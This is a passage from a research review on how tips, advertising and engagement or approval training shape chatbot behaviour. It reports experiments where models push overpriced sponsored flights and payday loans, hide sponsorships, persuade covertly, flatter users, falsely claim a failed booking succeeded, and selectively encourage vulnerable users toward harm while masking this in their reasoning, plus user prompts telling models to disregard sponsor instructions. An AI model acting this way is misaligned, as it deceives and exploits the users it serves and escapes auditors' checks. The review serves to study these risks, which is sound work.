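Some newer cases are more open about using AI, while others are harder to confirm. *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that fans could buy chats, photos, videos and live calls from an AI version of Phillips. Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, suspected that AI was behind accounts that promoted OnlyFans pages with personalised replies and voice notes. Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams on Twitch,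 can collect money from viewers in the same ways as a human streamer.

These reports are weak evidence of how payment affects a chatbot. The best account of FlirtFlow's methods comes from the man selling it, and nobody in the reports compared the same software under two prices. Neuro-sama would be a good subject for a study because Twitch chat is public. A researcher could record what the character says before and after each donation, and check whether its operator later changes it to say more of whatever earned donations. Gifts that users buy for companion characters would be harder to study because those conversations are private.

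### How far the comparison holds

Software costs much less than even a badly paid person. At Texting Factory's rates, a trigger message that costs 6 cents to write pays for itself if 6 percent of customers send back a $1 reply. A chatbot's message, at the half a cent assumed earlier, needs replies from only half a percent. A $5 tip would cover 83 messages from a human operator or 1,000 from the chatbot. A company using software can therefore pursue people who hardly ever pay, and it can message all of them at once, at any hour.

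But an AI's ability to serve everyone at once also weakens some reasons to tip. A viewer who pays for a streamer's attention is buying something scarce, and other people see the viewer get it. In a private chat, the software answers whether or not the user tips, and the user has no audience to impress or rival to beat. A company would have to add public rankings, or make the character withhold something until the user paid, to recreate those motives. The live-streaming results therefore apply better to an AI streamer than to a private assistant.

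A person may also refuse to do something shameful, or leave for another job. The accounts from Texting Factory suggest that this possibility is a weak safeguard when workers need the money. One operator found the sexual images shocking at first but was used to them within days. Another quit because the hours were too long for the pay, rather than out of shame. Still, operators sometimes used their own judgement. The company told them not to discuss suicide, but one former operator said he would tell a suicidal customer that he cared and beg him not to do it.

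Tips can also influence a streamer more directly than a chatbot. A streamer who notices that a joke earned $20 can repeat it that evening. A chatbot receives no money, so tips can change its behaviour only if the company considers them in training or product decisions, which it may not do.

Tipping also has an advantage over charging by the message, because the user can wait to see whether the service was any good. If a chatbot helps someone recover $300 for a cancelled flight, a tip rewards useful work, and spreading the advice over forty messages earns nothing extra. But if the app asks for the tip as soon as the conversation ends, the user can judge only whether the advice sounded good, and a confident promise of a full refund may earn more than an accurate warning that the airline will probably refuse. Asking a few weeks later, when the user knows what the airline did, would reward accuracy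 better, although fewer people would probably remember to pay.

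## Experiments with advertising in chatbots

Researchers have tested advertising in chatbots directly, whereas most of the evidence on tips and paid messages comes from human workers. In some experiments, researchers gave a model a sponsor and recorded what it recommended, and in others they recorded what people chose when shopping with a sponsored chatbot.

### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could choose between two flights with similar schedules. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. The system prompt encouraged the model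 to favour sponsors without strictly ordering it to. One version read: "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners."

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. All the models had the same instructions, so the differences must come from how the companies built and trained them. Larger models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

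The models had to suggest a single flight, and one version of the prompt told them to add nothing else. A real booking assistant could show both fares and let the customer decide, so these percentages may overstate how often an assistant would favour a sponsor in practice.

The prompt also described the customer, for example as a neurosurgeon or a warehouse worker. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64 percent of the time to well-off customers and 49 percent of the time to the others. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper gives 57 points in one place and 47 in another. Income may not explain the whole gap, because the well-off customers were travelling to concerts, holidays and retreats, while the others had family emergencies or an urgent problem with a landlord. A model might recommend the pricier sponsored flight less often to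 someone in an emergency, whatever they earn.

### Does the size of the payment matter?

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. They described each model's choices with the formula

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right).$$

Here $c_s$ is the price of the sponsored flight, $c_n$ the price of the other, $w$ the customer's wealth and $r$ the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The parameter $\alpha$ is a model's basic tendency to recommend sponsors, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's costs and the company's commission.

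Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the alternative costs $600. The extra $750 is 15 percent of the wealth of a customer who has $5,000, but less than half a percent for one who has $200,000, so a model that takes the customer's costs into account should recommend the sponsored flight less often to the first. Raising the commission from 10 to 20 percent increases the company's income from $135 to $270 per sale. Most models' recommendations varied with the customer's wealth. They varied less consistently with the commission, although some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

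*Just Ask for a Table*, a replication published a month later, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. This is how often the model recommended the sponsored flight:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent never changed the rate by more than 5 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 followed a request to favour sponsors but adjusted for what the customer could afford, with no sign that it was maximising the website's income.

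Such experiments can show only a limited amount about ad-funded services, because the researchers wrote the prompts and no advertiser paid anyone. The results show how much an operator could achieve with one sentence in a system prompt. A company that trained its model to increase ad revenue might get a different result, because the training would reward the model most for the sales that earned the most.

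### Undisclosed sponsors and payday loans

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88 percent of trials. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about fares, durations or stops, but on average, 65 percent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21 percent concealed the price. The prompt did not tell the models whether to disclose the sponsorship, so some of these omissions may have been oversights, though the customer lacks the information either way.

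The third experiment used sponsors that the user did not need or that might do harm. This time, ten models received a system prompt with instructions to promote sponsors when they believed it was necessary for the user's benefit. When the user asked for help with a maths problem, every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a sponsored study service in 47 percent of replies, Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 25 percent, and GPT-5.1 never did.

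Other users described money trouble, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent or unable to afford insulin for a younger brother. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of the ten models suggested these lenders at least 60 percent of the time.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
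|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | at least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | at least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The second column counts only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Grok, which pushed the expensive flight hardest, was the most open about the sponsorship. Claude almost never promoted the lenders but hardly ever disclosed a sponsor. Auditing only one of these behaviours could therefore give a misleading picture of how a model would treat users if advertisers paid for it. The companies have since released newer models, which might behave differently.

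### What the replication changed

*Just Ask for a Table* tested ten open-weight models, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. Only three of the twelve models recommended it more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. All ten open-weight models favoured the sponsor more often with well-off customers, but the difference was statistically significant for only three models individually.

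The results for the two retested models were mixed. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 percent of trials, well below the original result, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. When customers asked for the cheaper flight, GPT-3.5 brought up the sponsored one in 11 percent of trials, compared with 73 to 86 percent in the original study, depending on the condition.

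The replication's closest numerical match to the original may not be a real match, because the two values may be on different scales. The replication puts GPT-3.5's basic tendency to favour sponsors, $\alpha$, at 0.81, close to the original 0.86. The original values of $\alpha$ all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are probabilities. The replication's 0.81 is the value before $\sigma$ converts it to a probability of about 69 percent.

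The payday-loan result was more reliable. A keyword search counted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as promoting the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models as doing so in 958 of 1,000, but it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and put the search's error rate below 2 percent, though a search that was wrong 5 percent of the time would still classify all 30 correctly about one time in five. Even a 5 percent error rate would leave the share of replies promoting the lenders above 90 percent.

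The researchers also made three mistakes along the way, each of which changed a result by tens of percentage points:

- They gave the model that judged the replies too few tokens. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7 percent of the time.
- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning, and the software saved an empty reply.
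- The judge could read the tested model's reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It concluded that the customer knew about the sponsorship, so the rate of undisclosed sponsorship appeared to be 3 percent. In the final results for the open-weight models, it was 72 percent.

Even after these corrections, the results depended on which model judged the replies. Three models judged the same 1,000 replies and put the share recommending the sponsored flight at 47, 65 and 71 percent. Any single figure, including the one in the headline result, is therefore rough. Large differences between conditions are more reliable, because a judge that overcounts sponsored recommendations will usually do so in every condition.

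### How a user can get the cheaper flight

The largest such difference came when the customer's message included an extra sentence asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The open-weight models then picked the sponsored flight 1.0 percent of the time, down from 46.9 percent, and the two OpenAI models never picked it.

Unsurprisingly, asking for the cheapest flight worked. Asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines was a better test of whether users can overrule a sponsor, because it did not mention price. This cut the rate to 3.7 percent. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1 percent. Some models seemed to treat this as role-play and kept following the system prompt.

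Users did better than the operator at correcting the bias. Adding a system prompt instruction to act only in the customer's interests lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsor in over 90 percent of trials after the same kind of instruction. A company that wants to protect its customers should therefore measure the effect of its prompt, because such an instruction is not enough by itself.

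These user requests have limits. Customers have to suspect that there is a sponsor before they think of making such a request. The table can include only the flights that the website gives the model, so a company could protect its sponsors by leaving the $600 fare off the list. Someone who needs money for insulin tonight is also unlikely to ask for a table of lenders.

A chatbot can also steer users through the questions it asks before recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with a simulated shopping assistant. For example, if a sponsor's laptop has a long battery life but is heavy, the assistant might ask how much battery life matters but never ask about weight. The user may then end up with a laptop that is too heavy, even if they answer truthfully and the program that picks the laptop has no information about the sponsor. A neutral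 table would not help if it compared only battery life.

### Shoppers and sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether a sponsored chatbot changes what people choose. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and had each pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored and divided the participants among five conditions of about 400 people each. In four of the conditions, people chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

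| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book shown first with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

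Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Showing the sponsored book first in a chat raised this rate slightly, but the result was not clearly different from the search engine's. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. The danger therefore seems to come much more from the model's arguments than from the chat format or the position of the ad.

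Each participant's score is the share of their guesses about promoted books that were correct, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores. Most of the zeros came from people who noticed no bias. In the ordinary persuasion condition, only 22.3 percent of participants reported any bias, but about 80 percent of those participants' guesses were correct. When the chatbot concealed its aim, 14.6 percent reported bias.

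The chatbots praised the sponsored books and neglected the others. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They often tied a sponsored book to the reader's tastes while adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues found that these caveats and flat descriptions were the tactics most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books.

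All five models persuaded people about equally well, whereas the models in the flight experiment differed greatly. The most likely reason is the difference in instructions. A suggestion to favour sponsors leaves a model much more discretion than an explicit instruction to persuade, and the companies have trained their models to use that discretion differently.

### What persuasion earns, and what it costs the reader

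Suppose a shop earned a 50-cent commission on every sponsored book that a customer chose. Based on these results, 1,000 customers would bring in $112 through the search engine, $306 through the persuasive chatbot, $278 if the shop added labels, and $204 if the chatbot concealed its aim. The shop would lose much more by hiding the persuasion than by labelling it, because the chatbot had to tone down its arguments to avoid notice. In this example, commissions strongly reward persuasion, whereas a fee for each ad shown would reward it only if it also led customers to see more ads.

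The books were free to participants, so the experiment does not show whether people would have spent money badly. After choosing, they could swap the book for $1. Only 30 to 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most people gave theirs up for $1, so they cannot have cared much about it. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were probably about as good as the others, whereas an advertiser might pay to promote a product that is worse or costs more, as in the flight experiment.

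The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and barely changed for the search engine. Companies that rely on repeat customers therefore have some reason to worry about customers learning of the sponsorship. The experiment covered only one shopping session, so it cannot show whether customers would come back.

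### Ads woven into ordinary answers

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that mentioned products while helping with tasks other than shopping, such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. It guessed the user's interests and personality from the chat and picked a relevant product. The 179 participants used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 with no ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads that had a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Ji, Xu and Feng cite this experiment in their model of ad-funded plans.

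Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some mistook the links for sources, which made the chatbot seem more credible. Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled ads higher for credibility and helpfulness than GPT-4o without ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, the result shows that a company cannot rely on user ratings to find out that hidden ads are a problem.

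Survey participants became much more critical when asked about advertising, and many called ads in chatbots manipulative or intrusive. One teacher's cover letter included a sentence about using Canva, a design service the chatbot was promoting. Ads like this can harm a user who never buys anything, because the user may send the letter to an employer.

About half of the 58 people who were shown labelled ads did not notice the label, and only four clicked on it. Around 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the ads, often telling it to stop. GPT-4o usually prioritised these requests over the ads, while GPT-3.5 struggled to comply. One person complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise when asked. An ad-funded chatbot therefore needs to answer questions about its sponsors accurately, since many users will ask it before they look for a label.

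Adding ads had little effect on accuracy in most of the tests that Tang and colleagues ran on a smaller model. The model's score fell from 64.6 to 62.2 percent in general knowledge and from 30.8 to 28.2 percent in programming, but hardly changed in mathematics. However, a judging model rated the replies with ads lower in every category of a conversation test.

This chatbot advertised far more than a commercial one probably would. It included an ad whenever a reply was even remotely relevant to the product, averaging nearly eight mentions per conversation. Rarer ads might annoy people less but would also be harder to notice.

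### Ads that leave the answer alone

ChatGPT's ads sit below the reply, so the results on ads woven into replies do not apply to them directly. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it kept the answer the same and changed only the ad's position. It placed a short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it in 258 conversations. People then compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and gave 18,576 judgments.

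The researchers converted the judgments into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a position with average appeal scores 0.25.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People liked an unlabelled ad best when it blended into the later part of the answer. When the ad was labelled, they preferred it at the end of the answer, where they also said they would be most likely to click it. Labels may therefore reduce the conflict between users and advertisers over where ads go. Without labels, a company that follows its users' preferences would put ads where users could easily mistake them for advice.

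Every version had an ad, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have preferred a version without one. It also measured what people said they would click, not what they bought. The closest behavioural evidence comes from the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, where placing a sponsored item first had little effect. But the sponsored book was one of the chatbot's recommendations, and an ad in a separate box below the answer might influence people less. Neither experiment tested whether selling ads in such boxes would lead a company to make conversations longer.

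### When disclosure helps

In the book experiment, the rate of sponsored choices was 61.2 percent without the label and 55.5 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the result is compatible both with the label having no effect and with it cutting the rate by about 12 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

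A more specific disclosure worked better in another setting. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Some saw a label identifying it as an AI, and others saw a notice that it intended to persuade them. The notice about intent reduced persuasion. Few people could have learned anything from the AI label, since 98 percent of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI.

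People may not remember disclosures accurately. In the same study, 79 percent of those who saw the notice about intent recalled it afterwards, while 30 percent of those who saw no label said they had seen one. Surveys that ask users whether a company disclosed its ads could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often ads were disclosed.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from a sycophantic chatbot, some after a warning that it was sycophantic. The warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and made them slightly less likely to say they would return, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

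How well disclosure protects people may depend on what it lets them do. Someone who knows that a chatbot is designed to change their mind about a policy can discount its arguments and keep their earlier opinion. A shopper looking for a new novel often has no earlier opinion to keep, and a sponsored novel may be good. Someone who receives flattering advice would have to work out what an honest adviser would have said. This suggests that an ad label will protect people best when they can also compare the recommendation with something, such as a list of prices.

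### Ads or a fee

People who dislike ads in a chatbot may still choose them over paying. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* asked about 300 Americans which ChatGPT plan they would pick. Of those offered a free plan or a $20 subscription, 66 percent chose the free plan. Of those also offered a free plan with ads, 70 percent chose the one with ads. Just over half of the existing subscribers in that second group chose it too, though there were only 33 of them.

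Many people would evidently put up with ads to get a better chatbot without paying. This does not show that they like ads, because the plan with ads came with the latest model and full capabilities, while the free plan had an older model and more limits. To measure how much the ads themselves bother users, the researchers would have needed to offer the same model with and without ads and vary the price.

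In a second experiment, another group could also choose a $10 plan with ads. The free plan with ads was still the most popular, but only 30 percent chose it. Current subscribers gave the ad-free $20 plan an average rating of 72 and the free plan a rating of 40. The researchers argue that a second plan with ads makes the choice harder and discourages subscribers from downgrading. But they also changed the description of the free plan to say that it showed an ad after every search and gave no access to new features. That change alone could have made the plan less popular.

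In a later experiment in the same series, people reported being more engaged with a chatbot that showed longer ads than with one that showed shorter ads. The researchers suggest that short ads seem abrupt and offer little of value. They measured immediate reactions, so the result does not show that longer ads keep people using a chatbot for longer.

App reviews are more negative, at least about the ads people have already seen. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) found that 91 percent of the discussion of ads was negative, most of it in reviews of Microsoft's Copilot. Discussion of prices and subscriptions was 73 percent negative, and users complained about sudden paywalls and limits on free plans. The study suggests that people consider ads inappropriate in an assistant they need to trust. That may be true, but people rarely write a review to praise an ad, so reviews of almost any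 app would probably show something similar.

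## Experiments on rewarding chatbots for engagement and approval

In the advertising experiments, the researchers told the model to favour a sponsor. A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without such instructions, by rewarding replies that keep users writing or win their approval. Every argument that pricing shapes behaviour relies on the idea that the company rewards whatever earns money and the chatbot's behaviour changes as a result.

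### Selecting replies that keep people writing

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with simulated friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tested engagement rewards on live users.

The researchers used old conversations to label the chatbot's replies as successes or failures. In one version of the method, a reply was a success if the user sent at least two more messages after it. If the chatbot had sent six replies before the user left, the first four counted as successes and the last two as failures. The researchers trained a small language model on millions of these examples to predict whether a new reply would succeed. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but it now wrote four candidate replies to every message, and the app showed the user the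 one that the small model scored highest.

The labels don't record why a user left. A reply counts as a failure if the user leaves because it solved their problem, or if someone writing at one in the morning takes the chatbot's advice and goes to bed.

The method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent. In a 30-day test, the researchers assigned separate groups of new users to one of three versions of the scoring model or to no scoring. One version predicted whether the user would keep writing. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one.

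| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first version lengthened conversations most but did the least to bring people back. The third may be best for companies that sell subscriptions and also for those that are metered or ad-funded. If active users opened the app equally often in every group, the third version would produce about 52 percent more messages on day 30 than no scoring, compared with 39 percent for the first. Chai's routine tests lasted about twelve hours, which is short enough that the first version would have looked best. The length of a company's tests may therefore affect which version it chooses as much as its pricing does.

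Users of Zo, an earlier chatbot from Microsoft, showed a similar pattern. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions came back for fewer sessions than average. This is only a correlation, and some of these users may have satisfied their curiosity in one long chat.

Irvine and colleagues showed that a company can use ordinary usage records to make a chatbot more engaging within weeks, even with a scoring model about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. Some of the improvement in retention probably came from better writing, since users had less reason to ask for a new reply. The study did not measure honesty, dependence or harm.

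### Training a model on thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to win users' approval. They started with a small Llama model that already behaved safely in most cases and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, whose reactions served as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model to make approved kinds of reply more likely and disapproved kinds less likely. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tested.

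In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say it had booked the ticket. Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

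Another setting resembled therapy. Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made most users approve only of sound advice, while a minority approved of encouragement to give in. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from the background information it had about each user. It encouraged them to give in and gave everyone else sound advice.

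This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An auditor with a few test accounts would probably miss the problem, unless one account resembled a susceptible user. The model's written reasoning would not have revealed a motive either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Adding conventional safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

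Williams and colleagues gave every user's approval the same weight. A company that trained its model to increase revenue would give more weight to big spenders. If a companion app relied on big spenders as heavily as some mobile games do, those users would influence the model far more than the 2 percent did in this experiment.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. In the least realistic setting, users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice enjoyed it and gave higher ratings. Real users would react in more varied ways. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year that involved real people. In it, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

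### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. Two small open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In the more successful of their two training methods, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

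Each trained model then competed with its original version on new products, candidates and stories, where a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the texts for false or misleading claims. The results for the more successful method were:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
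| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

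Some of these increases are too small to be reliable. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products. If each model wrote one pitch per product, misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 for Llama and from 9 to 13 for Qwen, which could be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance.

The paper's summary also oversimplifies the trade-off by pairing a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales the most increased deception by only 5.7 percent.

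Success and deception did not always increase together. Llama won more readers on social media while making fewer false claims, and Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat less accurate without selling noticeably better. The results suggest that training a model to win customers often makes it less honest as a side effect, and that a company would have to check for this separately because it could not tell from the sales figures.

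El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The training therefore also made the model more persuasive to humans, though this test did not show whether the false claims were the reason.

### What people approve of

Training on approval is risky only if people approve of replies that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, people imagined a quarrel in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers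 instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or the reverse, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The flattering replies made people 25 to 62 percent more convinced they were right, and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in conversations about real quarrels. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

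People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. After discussing their own quarrel, they also trusted the flattering model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. A company that chose between the two versions based on these ratings would keep the flattering one.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because participants tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. The 13 percent could therefore mean that people like being flattered, dislike being told they are morally in the wrong, or both. The figure also measures what people said they would do after one conversation, whereas a subscription depends on what they do over months.

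This seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy made a chatbot less popular, but the two results are consistent if people dislike both harsh criticism and obvious flattery. In that case, a company that followed its users' preferences would settle on moderate flattery, which may be harder to notice than heavy flattery.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

People take longer to become dependent on a chatbot than to form an opinion about a quarrel. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

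People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which was about 42 percent more than with text. But for the same amount of use, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text, so a design that increases engagement does not necessarily increase dependence.

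The clearest warning signs were tied to how much people chose to use the chatbot. Those who spent more time with it each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day and the lightest about one minute.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The comparison between voice and text has a related problem because it adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself affected.

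The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time spent with other people, and the season could explain either change. To find out whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for instance by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

### A friendlier model

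*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to chat with a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted with it only once, forming a group with almost no exposure.

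They controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a trait. If $h$ is the model's normal internal activity and $v$ is the steering vector, the altered activity is

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model was warm, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the relationship, while with $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal. Three settings lay in between, including $\lambda = 0$, which left the model unchanged. Users cannot easily override a steering vector by asking the model to behave differently, as they can with an instruction in a system prompt.

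In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose, each accounting for about half of the change. People did not consider the friendly versions more helpful at any stage.

The results for attachment were different. To measure separation distress, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This distress was 6 points higher with the friendly versions and increased in every group over the four weeks. People's sense that the model understood them fell over the same period, and it fell faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. Four weeks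 of daily chats had no detectable benefit for people's mental or social health.

Most of the increase in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a slow build-up of attachment. The 6-point difference is between the friendly and cold versions, so it does not measure how much attachment a company would add by making an ordinary chatbot friendlier.

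Both appeal and attachment were highest when the model was moderately friendly. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was as friendly as their Llama model at $\lambda = 0.28$, which is friendlier than neutral.

The fading appeal is a problem for companies that train on immediate ratings. Ratings from first conversations would have overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. Monthly renewals provide later information but may not correct the mistake, because someone who enjoys the chatbot less may still renew to avoid the sadness of losing it.

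### Romance and long conversations

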